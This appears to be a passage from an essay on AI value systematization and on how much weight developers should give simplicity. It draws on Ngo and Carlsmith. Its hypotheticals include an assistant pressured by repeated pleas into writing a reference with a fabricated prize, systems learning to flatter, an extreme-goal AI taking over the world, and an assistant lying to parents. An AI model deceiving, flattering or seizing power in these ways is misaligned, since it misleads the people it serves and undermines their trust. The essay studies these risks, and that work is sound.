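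An AI system also has to settle conflicts between its values, and without a principle for doing so, it might follow whichever value is strongest at the time. Suppose the assistant's honesty has a strength of 6 and its helpfulness a strength of 4, and each plea from a user adds 0.5 to its helpfulness. The father asks it to write a reference for his daughter that includes a prize she never won. It refuses the request and his first four pleas. After the fifth, its helpfulness reaches 6.5 and it writes the false reference. The assistant still has all its values, but a user who keeps pleading can get it to do what he wants.

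A high weight on simplicity also doesn't guarantee that a system will end up with an extreme goal. Ngo lists ways an AI might systematize its values and says that two of them would be helpful. He presumably means the case in which human morality and cooperation with other AIs become "benevolence towards other agents", and the case in which obedience and human morality become doing what people would have wanted in some idealized setting. Both goals are about as simple as gaining power over the world. Ruth's assistant could find an even more modest principle, such as answering what people ask as truthfully as it can and doing nothing else, which would give it no reason to take over a school or the world.

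How extreme a goal is depends partly on how much of the world it covers and whether the system tries to maximize what it values. Carlsmith thinks that a concept like honesty is less likely to lead to strange results if an AI uses it to regulate its behaviour than if it tries to be as honest as possible. An assistant that maximized honesty might interrupt lessons to correct every small exaggeration, while one that only avoided deceiving people would not, even though its principle is just as short.

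Even benign principles can go wrong. "Benevolence towards other agents" leaves open how much other AI systems count, and there could soon be far more of them than people. If the principle is to do what people would have wanted in an idealized setting, what it requires depends on the setting. A simple principle can obscure these choices behind an appealing phrase, so it should be examined closely. But this is no reason to prefer a long list of principles, since each entry may obscure choices too.

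### Should developers choose the weight?

Developers will influence how much weight a system gives to simplicity, whether or not they mean to. They decide how a model's constitution handles exceptions, which explanations to reward, and how much mathematics to include in training. Ngo expected them to deliberately add pressure toward both conservatism and simplicity. If these choices affect how a system revises its values, developers would do better to measure the effect and decide whether they want it.

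There is a good practical argument for giving simplicity a low weight. Suppose a company has tested its assistant thoroughly on the thirty judgments. If the assistant's weight is 0.2 and stays there, the company can be fairly confident that the assistant won't give up two of those judgments on reflection just to have two fewer principles. If the weight is 1.5, the company knows how the assistant behaved before reflecting but has to guess how it will behave afterward.

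The argument for aiming higher is that training introduces mistakes, and a system that never gives up a judgment can't correct them by itself. If training taught it to flatter, it might do so for years. People have also improved their morality by revising it. Carlsmith's example is someone who first thinks eating meat is fine and later decides it is wrong. A company that fixed a low weight in every copy of its assistant might make the errors of 2026 harder to correct.

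Developers also have reasons not to choose at all. Ngo told a reader that neither fully systematizing one's values nor fully conserving them is desirable, and that finding the correct amount, if there is one, would take a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet. Zhao thought that condemning other people because of one's own taste for simplicity was self-assertive. A company whose assistant advises millions of people would be imposing its taste on a much larger scale. One reader of *Aligning to Virtues* argued that an agent must choose its own virtues, so a capable system would notice the pressure to adopt them and either resist it or end up with virtues that mean nothing. A system might likewise come to regard a weight on simplicity as something its makers did to it, and discard it at the first opportunity.

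These are good reasons for caution about the exact number, but refusing to choose one leaves it to whatever training happens to produce, which nobody has a reason to trust either.

Developers could instead make the number matter less. In the four cases, two assistants simplified too much, and to the same degree, but the one that then listened to its developers did less damage. A company could therefore train its systems to treat their dispositions as evidence of what people meant, and to ask before giving up any firm judgment for the sake of a principle. This would be enough for the poem and the letter. It wouldn't help with manipulation, where asking can itself be the problem, and it would give a good deal of power to whoever answers.

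Carlsmith also suggests letting AI systems reflect on their values, and perhaps even modify themselves, in secure tests to see what happens. A company could test copies of its assistant with weights on simplicity of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5, and publish which judgments each copy gives up and whether it returns to them when somebody objects. Even if Ruth's school has no opinion about the right weight, it would probably want to know, before buying an assistant, whether the assistant will one day start lying to parents about poems.
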